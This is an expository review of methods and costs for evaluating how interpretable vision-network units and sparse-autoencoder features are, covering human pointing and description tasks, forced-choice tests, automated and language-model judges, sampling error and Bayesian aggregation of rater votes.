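To score a click, the researchers need to know where in the photograph the feature really is. They use a heatmap made by a method called RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and records how the feature's activation changes. Let *p* be the percentile of the heatmap at the clicked spot, so that *p* = 0.90 means the value there is higher than at 90% of the pixels. Let *m* be the percentile of the average heatmap value. The score is

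- 0.5 × *p* / *m* if the click is below the average (*p* < *m*), and
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) otherwise.

If the average is at percentile 0.70 and the click at 0.90, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.83. A click at percentile 0.35 would score 0.25. This adjustment accounts for the different shapes of heatmaps. When a feature is active in one small spot, most pixels are far below the average, so a click at percentile 0.70 may have missed the feature entirely.

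In the first version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that a participant who clicks at random scores 0.5 on average. The current version omits this statement, which doesn't follow from the formula. A random click falls below the average with probability *m* and then scores 0.25 on average. Otherwise it scores 0.75 on average. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.40 when *m* is 0.70 and 0.5 only when *m* is 0.5. So the new task doesn't give every network the same chance level either. Compact features have a high *m*, which lowers their chance level, so this difference can't explain why networks with compact features did better.

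Random clicking is also an unrealistic baseline, because someone who knows nothing about a feature would probably click on the main object, where features that matter for classifying a photograph are often active. Colin and colleagues do not report a control for this, such as a version of the task with an uninformative explanation of the feature. The pointing task prevents participants from answering by elimination, but clicking on the main object may be another shortcut, and nobody knows how much it would raise scores.

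### Describing a feature

In a second task, participants see the same explanation of the feature, write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. This task tests what Colin and colleagues call semanticity, which they measure in two ways. Both use models that turn text or images into lists of numbers, with similar lists for items with similar content.

Plausibility is how well the description fits the images. The researchers cut a small square around the most active spot in each of the nine photographs and used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to compare the squares with the description. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of a different feature averaged 0.19. The small squares help because a description that just names the object can score well against whole photographs. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's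 bulging eyes" scored the same against whole photographs, but the more specific description scored higher against the squares (0.29 versus 0.261).

Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a model that compares sentences. The comparison uses no images, so it doesn't depend on CLIP. But people can agree and all be wrong, for instance if everyone names the most conspicuous object in the photographs.

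Because CLIP was both the judge and one of the six networks in the study, Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions again with six other image-and-text models. The two conventional networks came first and second with every scorer, and SigLIP came last with every scorer, including SigLIP itself. CLIP ranked third when it was the judge but fifth when BLIP was. All seven scorers could still share a bias, such as a preference for features that correspond to common nouns. They also test only whether a description suits a set of pictures, so they can't show whether the described property is what activates the feature.

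### Results for six networks

The final analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are the two conventional networks. Among the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The second column of scores in the table uses the same clicks as the first but makes the heatmaps with a different method, HSIC.

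| Network | Localizability, RISE | Localizability, HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 69.2% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 73.8% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 64.9% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 72.4% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 72.2% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 57.8% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

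ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models on all three measures of interpretability. The differences in plausibility are small in absolute terms but larger relative to the chance level of 0.19. SigLIP's margin above chance is a quarter smaller than ViT-S's.

The gap in localizability depends heavily on the heatmaps. With RISE, ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points. With HSIC, the lead is 1.4 points, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad order holds with either method, and ViT-B does stay first while DINOv2 and SigLIP remain the lowest two. But DINOv3 and CLIP look clearly harder to interpret than ViT-B with RISE, and almost as easy with HSIC. Participants also saw RISE heatmaps while learning about each feature, which may have made their clicks match RISE better.

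The SAEs are less likely to explain the ranking. SigLIP's SAE reconstructed its network's activations most accurately, yet SigLIP ranked near the bottom in localizability. The researchers also trained a second SAE for each network from a different random start. Between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the new set, and counting only those features changed no network's localizability by more than 3.3 points.

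However, the method of selecting features may favour the conventional networks. It picks the features that matter most for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, and ViT-S and ViT-B were trained to classify labelled photographs. Foundation models have many other uses, and their features for those uses might be easier or harder to understand.

### Capability, locality and human categories

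Colin and colleagues compared the interpretability scores with performance on three benchmarks: classifying photographs, labelling every pixel by the kind of thing it shows, and deciding which patches belong to the same object. They found no statistically significant correlations and concluded that interpretability is unrelated to capability.

With six networks, that is weak evidence, because a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlations for the first two benchmarks were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.60 for classification and from −0.54 to −0.77 for labelling pixels, so the more capable networks tended to be less interpretable. The third benchmark gave values near zero. Colin, Oliver and Serre report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that the networks' classification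 accuracy also varied little, from 78.2% to 84%. The results show that a capable network isn't automatically interpretable, but they don't rule out a trade-off between capability and interpretability.

Two other properties did correlate with interpretability. The first is locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's activation is within an image. It is 0 when a heatmap has the same value everywhere and 1 when all the activation is in a single pixel. Locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. An obvious interpretation is that people can see what to look at when a feature is compact, but have to work out what the active areas have in common when it is diffuse.

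The scoring may account for part of this. Locality and localizability both come from RISE heatmaps, and plausibility is based on small squares around the most active spot, which may contain all of a compact feature but only a fragment of a diffuse one. However, using whole photographs instead gave a similar ranking, and agreement is scored without heatmaps, so the relationship probably doesn't come from the method alone. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 in localizability, which also suggests that locality matters. But the two networks differ in other ways, and only an experiment that changed locality alone could show that locality was the cause.

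The second property is agreement with people about broad categories. In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and choose the one least like the others. Researchers then check how often the network's activations imply the same choice. When the images showed very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, the rate of agreement ranged from 40.8% for SigLIP to 50.7% for CLIP, against a chance level of 33%. This rate had a correlation of 0.84 with localizability and 0.85 with each of the other two measures. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as between species of butterfly, showed no significant correlation. On a second set of images, the correlations for broad categories were weaker (0.71 with localizability and about 0.6 with the others) and not significant.

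The study also mislabels these figures as rank correlations, which compare only the order of the networks. The scores that Colin and colleagues list for each network yield 0.84 only as an ordinary correlation. The rank correlation between localizability and broad-category agreement is 0.77, and with six networks a value at least that strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The 0.91 for locality can't be a rank correlation either, unless there are ties, because the nearest possible values for six networks are 0.89 and 0.94. The researchers also tested about ten properties against three measures each without correcting for multiple tests, which makes some chance findings likely. Colin and colleagues caution that six networks are too few to separate properties that tend to occur together. Locality and broad-category agreement are best regarded as promising hypotheses.

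### Confidence and accuracy

Asking people how well they understand a feature can give misleading results, though it would be much simpler than any of these tests. DINOv2 had the highest confidence but the lowest localizability and agreement. Participants were often sure what its features meant, but disagreed with each other about the meaning. The apparent clarity of these features may help to explain why other researchers have treated them as a reference for interpretable representations.

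Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). But the five networks other than DINOv2 rank almost the same by confidence as by localizability. ViT-B is first, DINOv3 fourth and SigLIP last in both rankings, and only CLIP and ViT-S swap places. The mismatch between the two rankings therefore comes mainly from DINOv2.

This helps reconcile the result with the 2023 study, in which confident answers about photographs were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost every network. That comparison was between answers about the same network, where a participant can tell an easy unit from a hard one. Comparing networks is harder. About 40 people did the pointing task for each network, which suggests that each person saw only one. If the description task worked the same way, participants had no features from other networks to judge against, and their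 ratings would be weak evidence of whether one network is easier to understand than another. Confidence was a reasonable guide for five of the six networks, but the ratings alone gave no sign that DINOv2 was the exception.

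## What human studies and automated scores cost

Money limits how many units people can judge. Estimating the average score for one network costs a few hundred dollars. Scoring every unit costs tens of thousands of dollars for a small network. Doing this for the hundreds of networks that researchers now compare would cost far more than anyone would pay. Most automated tests cost well under a dollar per unit, and some cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

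### What one answer costs

The 2023 comparison of nine networks gives the most detailed cost figures. Zimmermann and colleagues paid each participant $2.79, which covers about 11 minutes at their target wage of $15 an hour. Only the 40 real trials count towards the results, so each answer that counted cost about 7 cents in pay.

A usable answer cost more than twice as much, because the researchers also paid people whose answers they rejected. In all, 57,310 answers (43%) failed at least one check. Among other things, the researchers rejected people who:

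- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- failed more than one of the five trials that had an obvious answer
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500
- chose the image in the same position more than 90% of the time.

The rejection rate was this high even though only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate could take part. However, 10,570 answers were rejected only because a technical fault had let some people take part more than once, not because the answers were careless.

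The whole experiment cost about $12,000, including Amazon Mechanical Turk's fees, or about 16 cents for each of the 76,000 usable answers. Pay for roughly 3,300 sessions comes to $9,300, so most of the rest was probably fees.

Rejections also slow recruitment. The researchers needed 63 acceptable participants for each network and each version of the test, which meant recruiting about 110 at the overall pass rate. Other studies lost a smaller share of their participants. Colin and colleagues kept 377 of about 440 in their 2026 study, a loss of about 14%, and the first dictionary study lost 30%. The tasks and rules differed too much to show which recruitment website has the more careful participants.

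The $12,000 does not include the researchers' time spent designing trials, running pilots and, in many institutions, applying for ethics approval. Electricity for computing cost only about $300, nearly all of it for synthetic reference images. Making those images for 100 units of one network typically took 25 graphics processors (GPUs) 12 hours, whereas finding suitable photographs took a single pass through the collection.

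### How precise 30 answers are

Zimmermann and colleagues collected about 30 answers per unit for each version of the test. If people's true accuracy on a unit is *p*, and *n* answers are independent, the standard error of the measured score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the standard error is √(0.16 / 30), or about 0.073. About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true score, so a unit with a true score of 80% could easily score anywhere from 66% to 94%. The researchers had decided to accept a standard error of up to 0.1.

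Halving the sampling error in a unit's score takes four times as many answers. At 16 cents per answer, going from 30 answers to 120 raises the cost of scoring a unit from about $4.70 to $19. Comparing two units is harder because both scores have sampling error. With 30 answers per unit, two scores near 80% must differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

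The true error is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives, because the 30 answers are not fully independent. They came from ten trials, each shown to three people, and if a pair of query images is misleading, all three may get it wrong.

Averages for whole networks are much more precise than scores for single units, because the errors for different units tend to cancel out. In a pilot, unit scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the standard error of an average over 84 units is 0.15 / √84, or less than two percentage points. Testing 84 units requires 2,520 usable answers, which cost about $400. At this price, measuring how well people do by elimination on the seven networks that nobody has checked would cost about $2,800.

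For averages, it is also better to test more units than to ask more people about the same ones. Suppose researchers can afford *N* answers and divide them equally among *k* units. The squared standard error of the average is roughly

*σ*² / *k* + *w* / *N*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the units' true scores and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Testing more units reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

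Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot with 80 neurons. Random sets of 30 neurons typically gave an average within 1.4 percentage points of the result for all 80, and sets of 60 came within 0.6 points. The second figure makes the agreement look closer than it should, because each set of 60 contained most of the 80 neurons. But the general conclusion is sound, and their main study collected only about two usable responses per feature. Collecting so few responses per feature is a sensible way to compare networks, but it provides almost no evidence about whether any particular feature is interpretable.

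### From nine networks to 835

The $12,000 comes to about $16 for each of the 767 units. Zimmermann and colleagues also estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, or about $3.57 per unit.

A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) estimated in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* that human tests of more than 70 million units in 835 networks would cost over $1 billion. They do not show the calculation, but a rate of $16 per unit would give $1.1 billion. The rate from the GoogLeNet estimate would give $250 million.

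Most of the gap comes from the number of answers. The 2023 study collected an average of 99 usable answers per unit because it tested many units several times, with photographs, synthetic images and harder query images. The GoogLeNet estimate is based on about 30 per unit, enough for one version of the test. It also assumes about 12 cents per answer instead of 16. Pay alone, including pay for rejected participants, came to roughly 12 cents per usable answer, so the estimate may have left out fees.

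Testing each unit once with 30 answers, at the full 16 cents per answer, would cost about $33,000 for GoogLeNet and $330 million for 70 million units. The $1 billion figure is therefore about three times too high for the standard test, but $330 million is also unrealistic. Even with the money, finding enough participants would be impossible. The test would need 2.1 billion answers, and if each person could take part only once, as in 2023, that would require more than 50 million people even if nobody failed the checks.

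### Cheaper tasks for people

Colin and colleagues paid about 440 people $2.95 each to point to features or describe them. The total was about $1,300 before any fees, or 22 cents for each of the 5,895 features. Each feature cost less than in the 2023 study almost entirely because they collected fewer answers about it. Pay per usable response was only slightly lower, at about 10 cents compared with 12.

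Another kind of study tests a written explanation of a unit. Participants see a description such as "lizard" and mark which images contain one, and the researchers correlate those marks with the unit's activations. Each judgement costs only about 0.4 cents, because a participant looks through 15 images at once and has no reference images to study. However, a full test needs judgements on every image in the collection. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that testing one explanation of one neuron on 50,000 images, with three people judging each image, would cost about $600. A later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), reduced this to $2.16 by showing people only selected images and combining their judgements statistically. The study tested 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations for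 $2,160.

### Computing a score for image networks

The machine interpretability score (MIS) replaces the participants in the forced-choice test with a model that measures how similar two images are. It takes little compute because the demanding steps happen only once. A single pass through the photograph collection finds the images for every unit, and the similarity model converts each photograph into a list of numbers. After that, each comparison is a trivial calculation.

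Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel needed less than one GPU hour on average to score a network, and about 1,000 GPU hours in total. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU hour, scoring 100,000 units costs about $1.40.

This excludes the human data behind the score. The researchers used 5% of the units from the $12,000 study to set the score's one adjustable number, and checked the score against the full set. They then paid 236 more people $2.79 each, about $660 in total before fees, to test its predictions about new units. An automated score still needs human experiments, but it spreads their cost over many units.

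### Paying a language model to judge

When the judge is a language model, the main cost is usually the text it reads and writes, which providers charge for by the token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated the cost of several tests that give the judge a written explanation of a feature. In detection, the judge decides whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts the activation on every token. The estimates assume 100 passages per feature.

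| Test | Cost per million features, Llama 70b | Cost per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $187,000 | $2,191,000 |

Simulating all the tokens at once requires probabilities that the providers of the best closed models did not offer, so researchers using those models had to pay for the slower method. Paulo and colleagues also estimated that scoring with a small model that only compares the explanation with each passage would cost $500 per million features.

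Writing the explanations is much cheaper than testing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing them costs $200 per million features. That looks too low, since the 40 example passages alone would cost more than twice as much at the prices in their other estimates, but even a corrected figure would be a small part of the total. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), explanations for 540 features cost about $5 and scoring them cost $45. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about $0.0002 per description with GPT-4o-mini and $0.003 with GPT-4o. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests and revises each explanation over four rounds. This costs 34 times as much as writing one explanation without revising it, but still only $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o-mini and less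 than $0.13 with the most capable models.

Cost estimates also depend on what they include. EleutherAI, the research group where three of the 2024 paper's four authors worked, said that year that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The Llama figure is about $870 per million features, far below the paper's figure for detection alone. The cost of a test also rises in proportion to the number of passages it uses.

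Scoring has not become steadily cheaper since 2024. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used a model that picks from a list of possible answers instead of writing text, and detection cost $580 per million features, a tenth of the estimate for Llama. But Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, paid $28.76 to test 141 features of a model that predicts protein structure, about 20 cents each. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 40 intruder trials per feature.

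Jedryszek and Crook had tried to save money by limiting each of the judge's answers to 16 tokens. On 20 features that clearly responded to a particular amino acid, the judge then found the intruder only 17% of the time, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing, so the limit would have made clear features look meaningless. With up to 512 tokens per answer, the judge was right 97% of the time. Even then, a trial cost only about half a cent, compared with 16 cents for a usable human answer in the 2023 study.

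### Costs side by side

The tasks in this table differ, so a lower price does not necessarily mean better value.

| Source | Cost per unit | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 study | $16 | About 99 usable human answers, over several versions of the forced-choice test |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, GoogLeNet estimate | $3.57 | About 30 human answers in one version |
| Colin and colleagues | $0.22 | About two usable human responses, excluding fees |
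| Oikarinen and colleagues | $600 | Three human judgements on each of 50,000 images, for one explanation |
| *Beyond Top Activations* | $2.16 | Three human judgements on each of 180 images, for one explanation |
| Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel | $0.000014 | 20 automated forced-choice trials, at $1 per GPU hour |
| Paulo and colleagues | $0.006 to $0.055 | Detection on 100 passages, depending on the judge |
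| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts* | $0.09 | An explanation, plus detection and fuzzing on 100 passages each |
| Chen | $0.0006 | Detection with a model that picks from listed answers |
| Jedryszek and Crook | $0.20 | 40 automated intruder trials, without an explanation |

### How often researchers test with people

Human tests are rare in research on explaining AI more generally. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned a user test, human evaluation or something similar. They read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation method with people. Some of these tests involved only two or three experts, and 13 papers did not state how many people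 took part.

The true share is probably higher, because the search missed any study that described its experiment in other words. It would not have found the 2023 comparison of nine networks, whose title and abstract lack the required phrases. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. Neither survey shows how often cost was the reason for skipping human tests. Some of the papers that Suh and colleagues read claimed that such tests were unnecessary because their methods were explainable by design.

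## Getting reliable results from fewer human ratings

To check a written description of a unit, researchers usually show people only the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the description fits. This costs little because it takes only a few images, but an overly broad description can easily pass. A better test covers the unit's whole range of activations. Since 2025, researchers have worked out how to run one without paying people to rate every image.

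### Recall, precision and correlation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the usual procedure measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. Recall doesn't penalise a description for being too broad, and precision, the share of fitting images that activate the unit strongly, doesn't penalise one for being too narrow. Both faults lower the correlation between the unit's activations and labels of 1 for images that fit the description and 0 for the rest.

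Suppose a unit responds only to pets. Its activation is 1 on 20 photographs of pets and 0 on 980 others. Twelve of the pets are dogs, and 200 of the 1,000 photographs show an animal of some kind.

| Description | Photographs that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12 | 60% | 100% | 0.77 | 80% |
| Pet | 20 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Animal | 200 | 100% | 10% | 0.29 | 91% |

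The description "animal" has perfect recall, although nine out of ten animals don't activate the unit. The last column shows how often someone who believed the description would pick the right image when shown a random pet photograph and a random photograph without a pet, guessing if both or neither fit. On this test, a person who thinks the unit detects animals does better than one who thinks it detects dogs, even though "dog" predicts the unit's activations much better.

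The standard forced-choice test in image research therefore shares some of recall's weakness. Participants can score high even if their idea of what the unit responds to is far too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the test as a close relative of AUC, a statistic that measures how often an active input outranks an inactive one.

### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues used these two kinds of mistake to test the metrics. They start with the correct labels for a unit. In the missing labels test, they delete a random half of the positive labels, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score than it gave the correct labels in both tests.

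The tests covered 18 metrics, applied to real units from image and language models and to simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU (the overlap between inputs that activate the unit and inputs that fit the concept) and AUPRC (a summary of precision at different levels of recall). Recall fell by enough for 99% of the real units when labels were missing, but for none of them when there were extra labels. Correlation fell by enough for more than 99% in both cases.

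Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. If a unit is active on one image in a thousand, doubling the number of positive labels lowers a perfect AUC by only 0.0005, because the extra labels fall on a tiny fraction of the inactive images. The same change lowers a correlation of 1 to about 0.71. This insensitivity of AUC especially affects sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to be active rarely.

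The results were essentially the same when the researchers replaced a concept with a real broader category, which may be a less artificial error than adding random labels. They also tested the metrics on units with a known function, such as those in a network's last layer that each represent one category. They scored many pairings of units and descriptions and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairings highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores near 0. Correlation averaged 0.88 and recall 0.67.

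Correlation did much worse, at 0.66, when the researchers calculated it from 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, and it also failed the extra labels test. Several studies of language models have used such mixtures to save money, but the mixtures contain far too many strongly activating inputs, which makes correlation behave more like recall.

### Choosing which images to show

Computing the correlation over a whole collection requires a label for every image, so testing one description of one unit on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600. Labeling a random sample is cheaper, but the sample usually contains no examples of the concept. The validation set has 50 photographs in each of its 1,000 categories, so if a description fits just one category, a random sample of 180 photographs has an 84% chance of containing none that fit.

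*Beyond Top Activations*, by the same team and a fourth researcher, solves this with importance sampling. The idea is to show people the most informative images more often, then correct for having done so. The correlation over *N* images is an average,

*ρ* = (1/*N*) Σ *aᵢcᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* is the number of standard deviations by which the activation on image *i* exceeds the mean, and *cᵢ* is the same for its label. When a concept is rare, a few images that fit the description and activate the unit strongly can account for most of the total. The estimate varies least if the probability of selecting an image is proportional to the size of *aᵢcᵢ*.

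The activations are easy to compute, but nobody has the labels before the study. The researchers therefore use the image-and-caption network SigLIP to guess how well the description fits each image. They then select images with probability

*qᵢ* = 0.8*sᵢ* + 0.2*pᵢ*.

Here *sᵢ* is the probability based on SigLIP's guess, and *pᵢ* = 1/*N* is the probability under ordinary random sampling. Finally, they multiply each selected image's contribution by *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*, so that the estimate from *n* images is

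(1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)*aᵢcᵢ*.

An image that was 100 times as likely to be selected as under random sampling counts a hundredth as much, so on average the weighting cancels out the oversampling. The mixtures of top and random inputs lack this correction. The 0.2 gives every image some chance of selection, including images that SigLIP wrongly considers irrelevant, and ensures that no image counts more than five times as much as it would under random sampling. The researchers also don't know the mean and standard deviation of the labels, so they estimate them from the same images with the same weights, which can leave a small bias in small samples.

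A mistake by SigLIP at this stage makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation with 180 images per unit and no rater errors, the researchers grouped 2,048 units of ResNet-50 by how well SigLIP recognised the relevant concept. SigLIP was nearly perfect for about half of the units, and the typical error in their correlations was 9% of the true value, compared with 68% for random sampling. SigLIP did little better than guessing for a tenth of the units, where the error was about 27% with either method.

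### Combining votes from unreliable raters

People also make mistakes. In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for each of ten units, the researchers showed each of 600 photographs to nine raters. About 23% of the answers were wrong when checked against ImageNet's labels.

Errors at this rate greatly lower the measured correlation when a concept is rare. Suppose a description fits 50 of 50,000 photographs and one person rates them all with a 23% error rate. That person correctly marks about 38 photographs and wrongly marks about 11,500. Even if the description matched the unit perfectly, the measured correlation would be about 0.04 instead of 1. A majority vote of three such raters would raise it only to about 0.07, because they would still wrongly mark about 6,700 photographs. If the description fitted half of the photographs, a single rater with the same error rate would produce a correlation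 of 0.54.

Majority voting fails here because it ignores how unlikely the concept was to begin with. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule instead, which combines the votes with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes. Let *β* be the prior, *η* the error rate, and *k* the number of "yes" votes from *m* raters. The probability of those votes is

*L*₁ = (1 − *η*)ᵏ*η*ᵐ⁻ᵏ if the concept is present, and

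*L*₀ = *η*ᵏ(1 − *η*)ᵐ⁻ᵏ if it is absent.

The probability that the concept is present, given the votes, is then

*βL*₁ / (*βL*₁ + (1 − *β*)*L*₀).

With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, two "yes" votes out of three give a probability of about 0.15 that the correct label is "yes", and three out of three give about 0.66. Majority voting would record a "yes" in both cases. The Bayesian method uses the probability as the label, so a doubtful image has little influence on the correlation.

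The prior can also come from SigLIP, with a different value for each image. If SigLIP gives the concept a probability of 0.5, two "yes" votes out of three raise it to 0.77 instead of 0.15. Fewer votes are therefore needed, but the result is no longer a purely human judgement. SigLIP's mistakes now affect the answer itself, whereas when SigLIP was used to choose images, they mainly affected the answer's precision.

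The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If all three raters mistake a salamander in a photograph for a lizard, the formula treats their shared mistake as strong evidence. The researchers tried letting the error rate vary from image to image, but the results were slightly worse, perhaps because nine ratings were too few to estimate a separate rate for each image.

More careful raters would help too. Paid raters in the trial scored 0.40 for agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers scored 0.77 on some of the same images. If three raters who each make mistakes 5% of the time were unanimous, their ratings would raise a 5% prior to over 99%.

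### What the savings buy

*Beyond Top Activations* reports that importance sampling cut the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13 compared with random sampling, and that Bayesian aggregation cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three compared with majority voting. Together they reduced the cost of evaluating 1,000 pairs of units and descriptions about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. Rating every image for all 1,000 pairs would have cost about $600,000.

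Oikarinen and colleagues estimated larger savings in earlier versions of the work. Their 2025 preprint gave a 150-fold saving, based on a trial with five units and a measured rater error of 13%, and their workshop poster gave about 60-fold. The 40-fold figure is the best supported because it comes from a larger trial. But the changes show that such estimates depend heavily on the trial's units and raters, so a different group of raters could change the figure again.

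Using these methods, the researchers compared five ways of generating descriptions automatically. They described 100 random units in each of two image networks and tested each description on 180 images, with three raters per image. The best method was Linear Explanations, which normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts but here could use only one. Its average correlation was 0.18 for ResNet-50 and 0.25 for the transformer ViT-B/16. Two methods that use large language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones.

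The researchers attribute the low scores partly to methods that focus on strongly activating images and so produce descriptions that ignore the rest of a unit's activations. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to fit the whole range. The researchers' explanation agrees with the forced-choice experiments, where people's accuracy fell sharply when the query images were less extreme. The scores also depend on the units themselves. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, and no single concept could describe it well. Another unit, in ViT-B/16, seems to respond only to mountain goats, and its description had a correlation above 0.5.

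Part of the shortfall comes from the measure itself, because yes-or-no labels can't correlate perfectly with a unit whose activation varies among the images that fit the description, however good that description is. Rater errors that remain after aggregation lower the correlation further. A correlation of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that people understand only a fifth of the unit's behaviour.

The ranking of the methods is less certain because the version of Linear Explanations in the study used SigLIP to learn its descriptions, and the scores above also use SigLIP's guesses as the prior. With the flat 5% prior, the method's average correlation was only about 0.11. It still ranked first in both networks, but its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant in either.

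### SigLIP without the raters

A cheaper option is to use SigLIP's predictions as the labels instead of human ratings. In the trial, which used ImageNet's labels as the right answers, this automated score had only about 15% more error than the human study. It was as accurate as about 800 human ratings per description combined with the flat prior. The main study collected 540 ratings per description, so without SigLIP's prior it would probably have been less accurate than SigLIP alone.

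The researchers still regard human evaluation as the gold standard. They recommend using SigLIP alone when fewer than 100 human ratings per description are available, SigLIP combined with human ratings for up to about 1,000, and human ratings with a flat prior beyond that. Human ratings are more accurate when there are enough of them because people's random errors average out, while SigLIP repeats the same mistake on an image every time.

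These thresholds probably favour SigLIP too much for general use. The trial used descriptions from ImageNet's categories that the researchers considered unambiguous, and a network trained on captions should be good at recognising something like a lizard. Nobody checked SigLIP in the same way on vaguer descriptions such as "vibrant green elements in nature", which one of the five methods produced. ImageNet's labels can't show which images fit a phrase like that.

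Unlike participants in a forced-choice test, the raters in this kind of study only say whether a lizard is present, and never learn anything about the unit. The study therefore measures how well a description predicts activations, not whether a person could work out the pattern from examples. A low score may mean that the description is poor even though the unit is easy to understand.

### More units or more answers

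Researchers can estimate a network's average score more precisely from a fixed number of answers if they test more units and collect fewer answers about each. Spreading the 2023 comparison's 2,520 answers per network over 840 units instead of 84 would have reduced the standard error from about 1.6 percentage points to about 0.9, assuming that the units' true scores vary as much as they appeared to in its pilot.

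Colin and colleagues used data from their pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons to simulate studies with fewer judgements per neuron and studies with fewer neurons. The table shows how much the average score varied between random subsets of the data.

| Simulated study | Typical variation in the average |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all judgements | 2.9 points |
| 30 neurons, all judgements | 1.4 points |
| 60 neurons, all judgements | 0.6 points |
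| 80 neurons, one judgement on one image | 3.8 points |
| 80 neurons, three judgements on one image | 2.8 points |
| 80 neurons, one judgement on each of ten images | 0.8 points |

The table supports their preference for more units less clearly than they suggest, because the simulated studies used different numbers of judgements. One judgement on each of 80 neurons gives 80 judgements, while keeping all the data for 30 neurons gives several hundred. In the table, cutting the judgements to one per neuron even did more harm than cutting the neurons to 30. Their better argument is that the 80 neurons are a small sample of the network, so more judgements about them can't show what the other neurons are like.

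Researchers who want several answers about a unit should vary the images rather than repeat the same one. In the table, collecting three judgements on one image reduced the variation from 3.8 points to 2.8, whereas three independent judgements would have reduced it to about 2.2. Using ten different images reduced it by more than the number of judgements alone would explain.

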